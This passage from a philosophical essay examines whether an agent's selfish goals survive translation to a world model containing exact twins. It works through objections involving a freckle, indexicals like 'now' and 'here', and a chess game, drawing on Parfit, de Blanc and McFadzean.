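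Neither reply answers the more basic objection that A would still accept a pain of 10 to spare its twin a pain of 11. Ignorance about which twin it is can't justify this, because A feels the toothache and so knows it isn't the twin who is well. Parfit holds that if his Replica exists alongside him, it makes a real difference which of them will feel some pain. If so, an egoist has two different outcomes to choose between, though this doesn't establish which one to prefer.

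The objection casts doubt on the third premise, because invariance rules out a preference for one's own relief. It may also threaten the first premise. Guillot and O'Brien set pain aside because sensations may motivate someone without any thought about "me". If A's toothache moves it directly, A looks for a dentist without first consulting a translated utility function. A defender could treat that urge as a reflex that A's considered goal may overrule. Either way, the defender has to give up the common belief that people may put their own pain first, at least where exact twins are concerned. If the defender averages instead of adding, people's reasons to relieve their own pain will also depend on how many twins they have.

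### The freckle

Suppose A learns that it has an exact twin, and a week later learns that the twin has a freckle that A lacks. Learning about the twin changes A's goal to (a + b)/2. De Blanc's third desideratum is that nearly isomorphic models should have a nearly isomorphic translation. The freckle changes the model only slightly, so A's goal should stay almost the same. Another agent with the same original goal learns about the twin and the freckle together. Its new model has no symmetry, so it remains fully selfish. The two agents started with the same goal and ended with the same model, but one prefers (6, 6) and the other prefers (10, 0).

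Parfit's Combined Spectrum shows why this is troubling even to somebody who cares about identity. If there were a sharp line in the spectrum, replacing a few more cells would determine whether a person lives or dies, and Parfit finds it hard to believe that such a trivial change could matter so much. It seems just as hard to believe that a freckle could determine whether a twin gets half of A's concern or none.

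McFadzean objects that an egoist's mark may no longer single it out in a better model. A goal averaged over the twins faces the reverse problem, because a better model may reveal a freckle that distinguishes them, which would end the averaging.

One can repair the jump by giving near-twins part of the weight. Let dⱼ measure how badly individual j fits the old model's description of the agent, with 0 for a perfect fit. Each individual j then gets the weight

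exp(−βdⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−βdₖ),

where the sum runs over all the candidates and β sets how quickly concern falls as the fit gets worse. This is a standard way of turning mismatches into weights, although nobody seems to have proposed it for selfish goals. If A fits perfectly and B has a mismatch of d, A's weight is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). With β = 10, this gives the following values.

| B's mismatch d | A's weight | Value of (10, 0) | Preferred to (6, 6)? |
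|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 5.2 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 9.9 | Yes |

The preference changes at a mismatch of about 0.04, but the weights change continuously. A's weight and B's differ by at most βd/2, so the rule also satisfies the kind of bound that Kaba and Ravanbakhsh proved for smooth equivariant functions.

The weights depend on how one measures d. De Blanc's Kullback–Leibler divergence is unsuitable for simple rearrangements because it becomes infinite whenever one model is certain of something that the other rules out. If A's mirror never shows a freckle and B's always does, B's weight would drop to zero and the jump would return. A bounded measure avoids this. The weights also depend on what the old model described. If it contained no freckles, as the old diamond model contained no neutrons, A and B fit it equally well and the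 freckle affects neither weight.

Even with a good measure, the repair has side effects. Suppose the world contains a million strangers, each with a mismatch of 1. At β = 10, each stranger gets about 0.00005 times A's weight, but together they get about 45 times A's weight, and A's share falls to 0.02. A larger β prevents this and makes near-twins count for less. Repeated changes of model also weaken the goal. If A's payoff keeps a weight of 0.73 after one translation, a second translation with the same rule and mismatch lowers it to about 0.61. After enough translations, it approaches a half. De Blanc's demand that isomorphic models should have an isomorphic translation would rule out this weakening when the model hasn't really changed.

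The freckle challenges the second premise, which requires an exact symmetry. A defender who adopts graded weights gives up that exactness and can no longer derive invariance from the irrelevance of labels, because no renaming leaves the freckled model unchanged. The weights then also depend on β, which the old goal does not contain. A defender who keeps exact symmetry must accept that a freckle can determine whether an agent is an egoist.

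### "Now", "here" and "I am A"

If goals may not depend on which twin is "me", perhaps they may not depend on which time is "now" either. In a world where two kinds of day alternate forever, and whose rules stay the same when the two kinds are swapped, an agent that wants to avoid pain today would have to care equally about both kinds of day. The same reasoning seems to remove "here" from the goal of someone who wants the room they are in to be warm.

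For "now", this consequence is not obviously absurd. Prudent people are supposed to care about tomorrow's pain as well as today's, and many would think it an improvement to drop "now" from their goals. Parfit uses this in *Reasons and Persons* to challenge egoists. He calls the self-interest theory incompletely relative, because it lets reasons depend on *who* one is but not on *when* one acts. An egoist who objects to losing "me" therefore has to explain why losing "now" was acceptable.

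Guillot and O'Brien would resist at both points. They hold that the present has a special claim on an agent, because an agent can act only in the present, and they say the same about the actual world. They think someone who cannot see these claims is in some way irrational. But a special kind of claim need not be a greater one, as with the self. Updateless agents already depart from a strict concern with the actual world, since they pay in the counterfactual mugging for the sake of an outcome they know did not occur.

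McFadzean accepts the consequence for "here". According to *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, he thinks valuing outcomes near one's own location fails even without duplicates. His restriction applies only to terminal values, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent may still protect itself, or keep its room warm, as a means to something else. This makes the view livable for an agent with a large impersonal project, but less so for a person who keeps warm mainly because being cold is unpleasant.

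The belief "I am A" is harder for a defender to handle. Suppose A holds the red card and believes "I have the red card". If the twins trade places while "I" still refers to A, the belief becomes false, although no rule of the model distinguishes the two states. The standard used to reject A's selfish goal would make this belief incoherent too. But the belief is coherent, because beliefs about oneself are equivariant and don't have to be invariant. They change with the evidence, so when B has the red card, B should believe "I have the red card".

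Zuboff treats the belief as less informative than it seems. His *An Introduction to Universalism* argues that every conscious state would equally seem to itself to be the only one that was "this experience", so a thinker who picks himself out this way has found nothing special. That may be right about what makes someone a subject, but it doesn't help the twin decide which card to read out, just as it wouldn't help Lewis's amnesiac find his way out of the library.

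A defender could say instead that beliefs depend on evidence and goals do not. A has evidence, which B does not have, that it holds the red card, but no evidence could show that A's payoff is the one worth pursuing. This difference is real, but the egoist is not asking for evidence that its payoff is special. Its old goal was about whoever held the goal, and a centred utility function lets the goal refer to its holder, just as the belief does.

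This objection targets the third premise, where the argument moves from equivariance to invariance. To keep invariance, a defender must give up the parallel between belief and desire and explain why a mark is legitimate in one but not the other. McFadzean's theorem does not explain this, because it applies the stricter standard to valuations from the start.

### A game of chess

Averaging eliminates some goals entirely. In the two-state example, an agent that wanted to be in one of the states ended up indifferent between them. The same happens in a game of chess between twins A and B, where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Their average score is ½ however the game ends, so once A has translated its goal, it no longer cares whether it wins, and neither does B. Wanting to win a game is harmless, and it seems wrong that an agent should lose that goal because its world model changed.

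If A cares only about winning, a draw is worth no more to it than a loss. After averaging, every decisive game is worth ½ and every draw is worth 0, so A wants somebody to win but doesn't mind who, and it might play for a quick defeat.

Armstrong mentions Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies have opposed goals. He observes that a psychologically selfish agent is like a fifty-fifty mixture of her and an agent that adds up everyone's welfare. Averaging keeps only the part of the goal that the copies share. In chess the shared part is constant, so the goal consists entirely of the opposed part, which averaging removes.

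A defender might say that some of these losses come from poor description. Suppose A wants to return a book to B. If the model records only who holds the book, averaging makes A indifferent about returning it. If the model also records who owns the book, A's goal becomes "the owner has the book". That goal is invariant, because swapping the twins changes both who owns the book and who holds it. Likewise, a preference for the left of two identical coat hooks survives if A can describe that hook as the one nearer the window. On this view, averaging erases only preferences that the agent has not connected to a fact in its model.

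Chess casts doubt on the fourth premise. The translated goal has the required form, a weighted sum of the twins' payoffs with positive weights, but it keeps nothing of the old goal, so that form does not guarantee that a translation preserves a goal's content. A defender can either give up the claim that translation preserves content and say that wanting to beat an exact twin was never a coherent goal, or add a fact to the model, as with the owner of the book. If the model records the colours, "White wins" is an invariant goal, but there would be no contest if both twins adopted it. Each player also needs the fact of which colour it is playing itself, and adding that fact to the model gives the egoist a mark that distinguishes it from its twins.
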